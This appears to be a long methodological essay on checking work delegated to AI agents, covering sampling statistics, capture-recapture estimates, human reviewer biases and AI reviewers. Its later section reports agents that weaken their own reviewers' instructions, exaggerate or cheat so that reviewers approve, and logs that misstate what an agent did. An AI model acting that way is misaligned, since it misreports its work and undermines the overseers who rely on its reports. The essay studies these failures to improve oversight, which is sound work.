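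Even carefully built checkers can fail, though these audits don't show how often checkers for everyday work are defective. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark the company had recommended, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Experienced engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

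Tests written by an AI system may also reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had their system write checkers for Terminal-Bench from the task description, without seeing a solution. The checkers rejected most of the bad solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A failure on such a test is weak evidence against the work until the reviewer has seen the test accept correct work.

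The easiest damaged copy to make is one with none of the work done. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Running the tests on the old program would also have shown how little they could reveal about Greenblatt's half-finished restructuring job.

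## How much to sample and what a clean sample shows

Software can test all 40,000 hospital records, but some work needs a person to look at each item. Suppose 1,000 patients had no severity score, and the agent assigned scores from the nurses' notes. A reviewer picks 60 of those scores at random, compares them with the notes and finds no errors. How many of the other 940 could still be wrong? The same question applies to citations, code changes and other work made up of many similar items.

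### The rule of three

If a share p of the items is wrong, a randomly chosen item is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 60 clean items the limit is 3/60, or 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 scores could be wrong. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that after no events in n patients, three events in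 another n are still quite possible.

The limit depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the batch. The two clinicians in the hospital example read 200 of the 40,000 records. If the agent's readmission labels matched theirs every time, the limit would be 1.5%, or 600 records in the full batch. The programme's apparent benefit was 300 fewer readmissions among 10,000 patients, so it would disappear if half of those 600 records were programme patients whose readmission the agent had missed. The reviewer should therefore start from the error rate that would change the decision and choose a sample large enough for a clean result to rule that rate out.

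The 5% is an upper limit, and the error rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when they feed into a later decision, and recommends using all the available information instead. After finding no errors in 60 items, a reviewer who had thought every error rate equally plausible would expect about 1.6% of the items to be wrong. If earlier jobs had suggested 2%, and the reviewer gave that record as much weight as 100 checked items, the expected rate would be about 1.3%. An expected-loss calculation like the one for ranking checks should use the expected rate instead of the 5% limit.

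### When the reviewer misses errors

The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only a share c of them sees errors at the rate c × p, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(c × n)

If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, finding none in 60 items still allows an error rate of up to about 10%, and the reviewer would have to check 120 to bring that limit back to 5%. That catch rate is realistic. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average.

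The catch rate is usually an estimate too. If it comes from a trial in which the reviewer found five of ten known errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. With a catch rate of 19%, the upper limit on the error rate after 60 clean items would be 26%.

False alarms distort a measured rate in the other direction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with content labelled by a language model, gives the relation

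share flagged = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true error rate, r the catch rate and f the share of right items that the checker wrongly flags. Suppose a checker flags 4% of the items and has a catch rate of one half. If it never raised a false alarm, the true rate would be 8%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of right items, the true rate would be 6.1%, and at 3% it would be only 2.1%. Measuring such a small f takes many items that someone has confirmed to be right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both rates from a set of items that a person and the AI judge have each labelled. For a sample of 60, it is simpler to have someone confirm every reported error before counting it.

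### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A random sample is good for estimating how common errors are but bad for finding one particular error. If an agent makes 1,000 changes to a hospital's software and one of them exposes patient records, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including that change. The reviewer would need to check 950 changes to have a 95% chance of including it. Even if ten changes exposed records, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time.

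When one bad item could do serious harm, the reviewer should take a targeted sample by checking the places where such an item is likely to be, such as every change that touches access permissions. A targeted sample often finds more errors per hour, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole. If 12 of 60 targeted changes are bad, that doesn't mean 20% of all the changes are. If none is bad, the other changes are probably even safer, but only if the reviewer was right about where the risk was. In the cancer trials that Stenning and colleagues studied, most of the hospitals that raised few concerns also had serious problems.

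A stratified sample can do some of both jobs. The reviewer divides the items into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's results by the group's size. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 severity scores come from long or contradictory notes, the reviewer might check 30 of those and 30 of the other 900.

| Group | Scores | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
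|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult notes | 100 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Other notes | 900 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 7 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%. Dividing the seven errors by the 60 scores checked would have given 12%, because difficult notes are overrepresented in the sample. Sampling them more heavily also leaves the reviewer knowing less about the larger group. Even if all 30 scores checked from that group had been right, about 10% of the 900 could still have been wrong. The method for policy-violating content uses the same principle, but it gives each item its own chance of selection, based on a risk score, and corrects for the unequal chances afterwards.

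The limits for separate groups can't simply be added or averaged to get the limit for the whole. If three equal groups each yield 60 clean items, each group's limit is 5%, but the limit for the whole is 3/180, or 1.7%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that each such limit is pessimistic, and that combining them compounds the pessimism.

Dropping items that are hard to judge turns a random sample into a biased one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes AI agents recomputing the answers to 1,047 test questions in MedCalc, a clinical benchmark. They reached a confident answer on 887, and the original answers to 286 of those looked wrong, which is 27.3% of the full set. A separate audit gave 26.6%. The agreement between the two figures is only limited reassurance, because the 160 questions left out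 were the hard ones. If every original answer to those were wrong too, the rate would be 43%. A reviewer who can't tell whether a severity score is right should report it as undecided and give the error rate with and without it.

### After the first error

When the sample contains an error, the rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning still gives an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate at which a sample of that size would contain that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time.

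| Errors found | Upper limit if the sample was 60 | Sample needed for a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 124 |
| 3 | 12.4% | 153 |

Audits of AI output often find a few errors. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents deal with a user simulated by a language model. Human reviewers found no breach of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. If those 100 were a random sample, the breach rate across all conversations could still be as high as about 7.6%.

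Using the last column of the table as a stopping rule gives bad work extra chances to pass. The reviewer would check 59 items, go on to 93 after one error and to 124 after two, and stop as soon as the limit reached 5%. If exactly 5% of the items are wrong, the work passes the first check 4.9% of the time. Allowing one extension raises the chance of passing to 7.5%, and allowing two raises it to 9.3%.

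The reviewer can avoid this by fixing the whole plan in advance and making each step slightly stricter. For a 5% limit, this plan works:

1. Check 72 random items, and accept the error rate if all are right.
2. If exactly one is wrong, check 26 more, and accept only if all of those are right.
3. In every other case, stop sampling and either check everything or send the work back.

Work with a 5% error rate passes this plan just under 5% of the time. Work with a 1% error rate passes 76% of the time, compared with 55% if the reviewer checks 59 items and allows no errors. The extra checking mostly benefits good work, which would otherwise often fail because the sample happened to include one error.

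Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use the same kind of test to decide when an organisation can release AI answers without human review. One model writes an answer, another scores it, and the organisation chooses the minimum score for release. Experts judge a fixed number of answers that would have been released, regardless of how many turn out to be right. Because the method tests many possible cut-offs, it requires stronger evidence for each to guard against one passing by luck.

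Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2% on average, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the checking model either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. Cho and Sun also prove that the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. An agent with 4% errors would therefore need roughly 16 times as many judgements as one with 1% errors to show that it meets a 5% limit.

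The reviewer should also find the cause of an error before drawing more items. If one ward records severity on a reversed scale, the agent may have misread every score from that ward. The reviewer should check all of them, but these targeted checks don't count towards the random sample. Correcting the one wrong score in the sample doesn't make the sample clean, because the other wrong scores remain uncorrected. After the agent repairs the work, the reviewer needs a new random sample, because the old one was drawn from the earlier version.

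### Planting errors to estimate the rest

Sampling estimates the errors in items nobody has reviewed, but reviewers can also miss errors in work they read in full. One way to estimate how many they missed is to plant errors in a copy before the review and measure the share they catch. Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert.

Suppose the hospital group plants ten errors, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real ones. If the reviewers also caught 60% of the real errors, there were 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, and six remain undetected. This estimate is rough because only ten errors were planted. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real errors between about 10 and 34.

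A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose there are 20 real errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 45% of the real ones. They would find nine real errors, estimate a total of ten, and conclude that one remained when 11 did.

The catch rate can differ greatly by type of error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that an AI system called Reviewer3 caught 35% of the experimental errors planted in papers but only 10% of the reasoning errors. Someone who had planted only experimental errors would estimate about three real reasoning errors for each one found, when the estimate should be ten. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten sources. The model checking the table caught one of ten wrong publication dates and missed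 every entry affected by swapping two columns or swapping rows. When the catch rate is zero, the calculation gives no estimate, because any number of real errors of that type could remain.

The group should therefore plant several types of error and make a separate estimate for each. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) has a useful set for written reports, including a number in the abstract that contradicts the results, a claim stronger than the evidence, and a trend reported in the wrong direction. Copying real errors from earlier jobs is probably better, although these include only errors that somebody found.

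### Two independent reviewers

The group can also estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any, by comparing what two reviewers find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many animals in the next catch are marked. With reviewers, an error that both find is a recapture.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with six in common.

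| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, a catch rate of one half. If that rate holds for all the errors, the second reviewer's 10 are half of the total, which is therefore 20. Between them they found 16, so four remain. In general, the estimate is

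N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found. In simulations of two-person code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a variant by Chapman worked best for deciding whether to review again:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

This gives 19.4 for the example. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to two automated ways of classifying markets and gives the variance of the estimate as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/((m + 1)²(m + 2)). For the two reviewers, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 25 errors, so zero to nine errors could remain undetected.

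The estimate is nearly useless when the reviewers find few of the same defects. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one AI reviewer found 12 defects and another found none. The basic formula then divides by zero. Chapman's formula gives a total of 12, which suggests that no defects remain, but the second reviewer's failure to find any is no evidence of that.

The method also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which real errors are not. If two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones, each finds 12 on average, with about eight in common. The method then estimates 17 errors when there are 40. The estimate is too low because the reviewers, though working independently, found mostly the same obvious errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*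 (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the known number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

If neither of two reviewers can detect a certain kind of error, the estimate leaves out every error of that kind. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured a similar problem using logs in place of reviewers. The study replayed AI agents' sessions, each with a known total of 316 to 353 actions, while shutting down and restarting the software that carried two of the logs. The estimate from those two logs alone was about 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.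 The logs had lost many of the same actions, so they overlapped heavily on the rest, and nothing in the estimate showed that it was wrong. Comparing the logs with a different kind of record, the state in which the agents left the system, gave an interval that contained the true count in 269 of the same 277 runs, or 97%. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers that rate to 90%.

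AI reviewers may have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to name similar limitations in research papers, while human experts generally named different ones. A large overlap between two models could mean that few errors remain, or only that both models notice the same things. Stopping after a clean round has the same weakness. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes audits that ended with a clean ninth round, but models from one family had both written and audited the material. By the paper's own account, the result showed only internal consistency.

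False reports push the estimate up. If one reviewer reports an error that isn't real, the other is unlikely to report it too, so it adds to one count but not to the overlap. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on a computer-checked proof written largely by AI. They counted how often files in the proof used results from other files, and compared a simple text search with a complete index. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and the estimate was 91,000 when the true count was 74,660. The 95% interval was less than 1,300 wide and far above the true count. The estimate is also too high when reviewers specialise, for instance when one checks the code and the other the prose, because they rarely find the same error.

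The hospital group can reduce both problems by confirming each reported error and making a separate estimate for each type. The main problem left is that the estimates tend to undercount the remaining errors. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to review again, but a low one is only weak evidence that the group can stop.

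## What human reviewers catch and how to organise their work

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what they have seen before judging the work. Reviewers usually read the AI's answer and explanation, then decide whether to agree. Recent experiments suggest that this is a poor way to find errors.

### When an AI helps people judge

The largest recent study is by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI assistant had deceived someone. For each question, three people answered without help and three others answered with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as a committee's verdict.

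One kind of help came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other came from Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Although the committees were less accurate overall than either model, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, which is a good reason to keep people in the review.

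With help, overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on the questions the helping model got wrong when tested alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. The table gives the Sonnet results per 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with suggested answers |
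|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

The first row matters to a reviewer because rejecting good work wastes time. But a review catches errors only in the second row, and the committees lost almost half of their corrections there. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed this loss.

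Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. But the helped groups did better on the first row, whereas weaker recruits would probably have done worse on both. A more serious limit is that most questions were short and the participants were online workers rather than professional reviewers.

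The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, where the helping model could not search the web. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% of the time with the two kinds of help.

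### Reading the agent's log

Delegated work often comes with a log, and reviewers might try to catch more errors by reading it more closely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, steps and screenshots.

In the first study, people ran the agent themselves and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two.

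The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The process for the aquarium passes might look reasonable too, even though it included an invented price.

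Each percentage comes from about 23 judgements, and each summary had its own tasks, so the differences may be due to the tasks. The specification also took the longest to review.

The researchers built a new interface around the specification for the third study. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a real gain in accuracy. Still, the hospital group should not treat a reviewer's confidence after reading a clear summary as evidence that the analysis is right.

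### Researching an answer after reading it

Reviewers can also look for evidence outside the agent's own material. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Modulo Research, tested how well this works. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

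The participants ended up 73% accurate with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4's answers were 75% accurate, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every one unread. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

Their explanations help show why. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But someone who knows little about evidence law may find no contradiction whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose such a person finds none for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If they start out 75% confident that the AI is right, finding none should raise their confidence to only 77%.

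The research helped somewhat, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong. But a later group's confidence in wrong answers also rose, even though they could earn $15 for each right answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, adds results from ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI's answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The scores of those who saw GPT-4's answers were much closer together, which suggests that the answers led people towards the same judgements, though ten people are too few to settle much. If two hospital reviewers have both read the agent's report, they may miss the same errors, and comparing their findings would then underestimate how many remain.

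### Why people go along with errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little attention to evidence against it. A fluent explanation can strengthen this bias because it gives the reader reasons to agree, and a non-expert may not know any reasons to disagree. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

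People may defer even when they have doubts. In one case from Shi and colleagues, a trading agent told its manager that insider tips had played a part in a purchase. All three people who judged the message without help correctly said it was not deceptive. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, although they were less confident than the first group.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Telling reviewers to distrust the agent could therefore lead them to reject more good work while still giving the agent's most confident errors the least attention.

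A second cause is anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their judgement towards it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

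When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks missed it by an average of 1.39 points if the mark of 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and by 1.59 if it was labelled as an AI's. That raw difference of 0.20 points is 14% of the colleague figure, while the regression estimate was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no clear difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness, but not leniency, as a sign of competence in an AI.

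The label shifted the teachers' marks only modestly compared with how far both groups were from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues report that the teachers anchored strongly on the mark they were given. Every teacher saw one, though, so the experiment can't show how well they would have graded without one.

The third cause is that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In experiments published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments showed that much of the increase in misses came from people becoming less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

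Airport security has the same problem, because nearly every bag is harmless. Many airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught each one. This makes threats appear more often and measures how many each screener finds.

Reading an analysis differs from searching a picture, so the exact figures may not carry over. But as agents improve, their errors become rarer, and a reviewer who has approved the last 200 items may look less carefully at the next one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a related problem they call approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

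### Judging before seeing the answer

The simplest precaution against anchoring is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes little extra time for the 1,000 severity scores that the hospital agent took from nurses' notes, because the reviewer has to read the notes anyway.

An epidemiologist can read the exclusion rule without the results and write down which patients it would remove and how that would affect the comparison. If the agent's report later changes her mind, she should name the table or record that did it, since a well-written paragraph isn't a good enough reason.

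The evidence for this step is indirect. Shi and colleagues draw on earlier work to suggest testing it. Participants in the main Modulo experiment judged first and still became more confident in wrong answers, so the step is not enough on its own. But a written first judgement lets others see when a reviewer has changed their mind and ask why.

### One question for each reviewer

It is better to ask each reviewer a narrow question, such as "Were the patients this rule removed more likely to return than those it kept?", than a broad one, such as "Is this analysis sound?" The broad question is hard to answer except from a general impression, and a competent report will usually make a good one. The closest support for this step is weak. It comes from the log studies, where the specification worked partly in this way by listing separate requirements to check.

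It also matters who answers the smaller questions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions for a cultural knowledge question set, so people mostly reviewed its answers. In another case, Gemini wrote smaller questions for comparing two replies to a worried writer, and nearly all the answers supplied with them favoured the worse reply. All three people given these answers chose that reply, though all three without help had chosen the other.

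Splitting the task can even produce errors that the model did not make. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's final answer was right, but people saw only its smaller questions and partial answers. Three people each relied on a different partial answer and named a different wrong director.

The hospital group should therefore write the questions itself and leave the answers blank. One person should be responsible for how the answers fit together.

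### Evidence in place of a summary

Reviewers should see the records, tables and failed runs that a claim depends on before they read the agent's account of them. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. The study supports this recommendation fairly directly, but it covers only one kind of task. The shopping cart case also shows why reviewers should look at what the agent did as well as its description.

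Evidence helps less if the reviewer looks only for what agrees with the agent's answer. The Modulo participants could search the whole web and still became more confident in wrong answers. The hospital reviewer should start from what the records would look like if the agent were wrong, as when designing a test.

Another idea is to show reviewers a case for each possible answer, but the results conflict. In an earlier Modulo experiment with 192 people, half read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. That half was not clearly more accurate overall, but it was more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

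Sonnet's three suggestions did not help in the same way. When its top choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of deception questions, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. This might be because the suggestions came with short rationales, while the Modulo participants read a full argument for each side. For a decision as important as which comparison group to use, it seems worth asking for the strongest case against the agent's choice, but not relying on it to persuade the reviewer.

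### Seeded errors and feedback

Seeded errors help estimate how many errors remain. Telling reviewers which seeded errors they missed also shows them that the work can be wrong in ways they don't notice.

The best evidence for telling reviewers the right answers comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. An assistant that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they weren't told the right answers, and 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation.

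These assistants had instructions to argue for wrong answers, and the questions were hard, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary review. But feedback had a large effect, and a real reviewer of delegated work may get none for years.

Warnings seem weaker. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ clearly. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the teacher study, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong.

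Planting enough errors to make errors common can take a lot of work. Suppose ten of the 1,000 severity scores are wrong, and reviewers miss errors as often as Wolfe's volunteers did. At that 1% error rate, they would find about seven of the ten. Adding 100 items with planted errors would raise the rate to 10%, and they would find about 8.4 of the original ten. The group would prepare and review 100 extra items to catch about 1.4 more real errors, and would probably get more false alarms as well. That could be worthwhile if a single error might injure a patient, but not for most tables.

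A plan that takes less work is to plant perhaps one error in every 50 items, mostly of the kinds that matter, and tell the reviewer soon afterwards how they did. Errors would be almost as rare as before, so any benefit would have to come from the feedback. The group should plant the errors in a copy of the work and keep a list of them, so that none ends up in the real analysis.

### Shorter sessions

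In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents. They base this on earlier research and did not test it.

The half-hour figure probably applies better to checking 1,000 similar scores than to judging whether a comparison group is fair, where frequent interruptions could do harm. The hospital group can find its own limit by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch early and late in a session. Shorter sessions don't have to reduce the total amount of review. Adding time isn't a reliable way to improve accuracy, though, since large increases in the time people took did not consistently do so in the study by Shi and colleagues.

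### Matching reviewers to the parts

The group should give its best-qualified people the parts that the rest of the work depends on. Less-qualified reviewers can struggle, as in the main Modulo experiment, where participants didn't know enough to recognise a wrong legal or surgical answer even after 20 minutes of research. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias may be weaker with expert judges.

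General expertise is not enough, however. Grading schoolwork is part of a teacher's job, but the teachers in Greece who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer reviews code in an unfamiliar language. A cardiologist may know a lot about readmissions and still miss a badly chosen comparison group.

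Reviewers without specialist training can be the right choice for some parts of the work. On one set of household robot tasks, committees working without help correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. On a set of insider-trading reports, the committees correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, but missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught. Reviewers' results on seeded errors of the relevant type are probably a better guide to choosing them than their job titles.

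For the hospital analysis, the group could divide the work like this.

| Part | Reviewer | Question | What the reviewer sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of readmission | A clinician who discharges patients | Which of these ten invented patients should count as readmitted? | The ten cases, without the code's answers |
| Exclusion rule | An epidemiologist | Were the patients it removed more likely to return? | The rule and the number removed from each group |
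| Comparison group | An epidemiologist who did not choose the design | How did the two groups differ before discharge? | Patient characteristics, without readmission rates |
| Severity scores | A nurse | What score do these notes support? | The notes, without the agent's score |
| Prose against tables | Any careful reader | What does this table show? | The table, without the agent's description |

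The person who combines the reviewers' answers should read them before reading the agent's report. That person should also consider the reviewers' doubts together, because each reviewer sees only one part of the work and may dismiss an overstatement that matters in combination with others.

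## Using other AI systems as reviewers

A second AI system can read far more of the work than a person can. In the hospital analysis, a nurse might check 60 of the 1,000 severity scores, while an AI reviewer could compare all of them with the notes, read the whole log and rerun the code. Greenblatt reports in his post for Redwood Research that a separate copy of a model gives a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if someone asks it to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. He found it much less reliable on harder work, partly because the AI that did the work can influence the review.

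### How the worker influences its reviewer

One of the four recurring problems Greenblatt describes is that an agent launching its own reviewers sometimes gives them instructions that produce a much less serious review. He tentatively attributes this to a learned habit of playing down problems. For example, the hospital agent could ask a second agent to confirm only that the tables match the text, then truthfully report that an independent reviewer had found no errors.

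An agent's write-up can also convince a reviewer that the agent achieved something it didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Greenblatt blames surprisingly gullible reviewers and agents that exaggerate.

He also found that a reviewer's scores can be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheat and overstate their results accomplish less but look better. This does the most damage when someone uses the scores to choose among several attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts oversell their results and the reviewer always scores those above the rest. Someone who runs five attempts and keeps the top-scoring one will get an oversold one 67% of the time.

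Finally, reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to look for.

These observations are informal, like the rest of his post, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But in a later experiment with newer models, reviewers also missed a lot when nobody told them what to look for.

### With and without a list of checks

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents through simulated workdays in which other AI systems play their colleagues. Its 100 tasks have 566 checks. Each check specifies one thing the agent must or must not do, how to determine whether it did, and what to accept and reject. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a workday done correctly passed every check and that each of about seven deliberately wrong versions failed the checks meant to catch it. An agent's run passes only if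 it passes every check.

An AI judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grades the benchmark's runs. To see whether the results depended on the choice of judge, the researchers also gave the checks to GPT-6.2 Astra, which graded 60 runs three times each. Its verdict matched DeepSeek's in 178 of the 180 gradings.

In another experiment, five models read 446 runs without the list of checks, three times each, and answered only whether the agent had handled the workday well. GPT-6.2 Astra agreed with the benchmark's verdict only 70% of the time. The two figures come from different runs, and the judges saw the runs in a different form, so the missing list may not explain the whole drop.

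The next table shows how the five judges did without the checks. The last two columns apply the Bayes calculation from the first section to a reviewer who starts out 70% confident that the work is right.

| Judge, without the checks | Good runs approved | Failed runs rejected | Chance the work is right after approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 69% | 84% | 50% |
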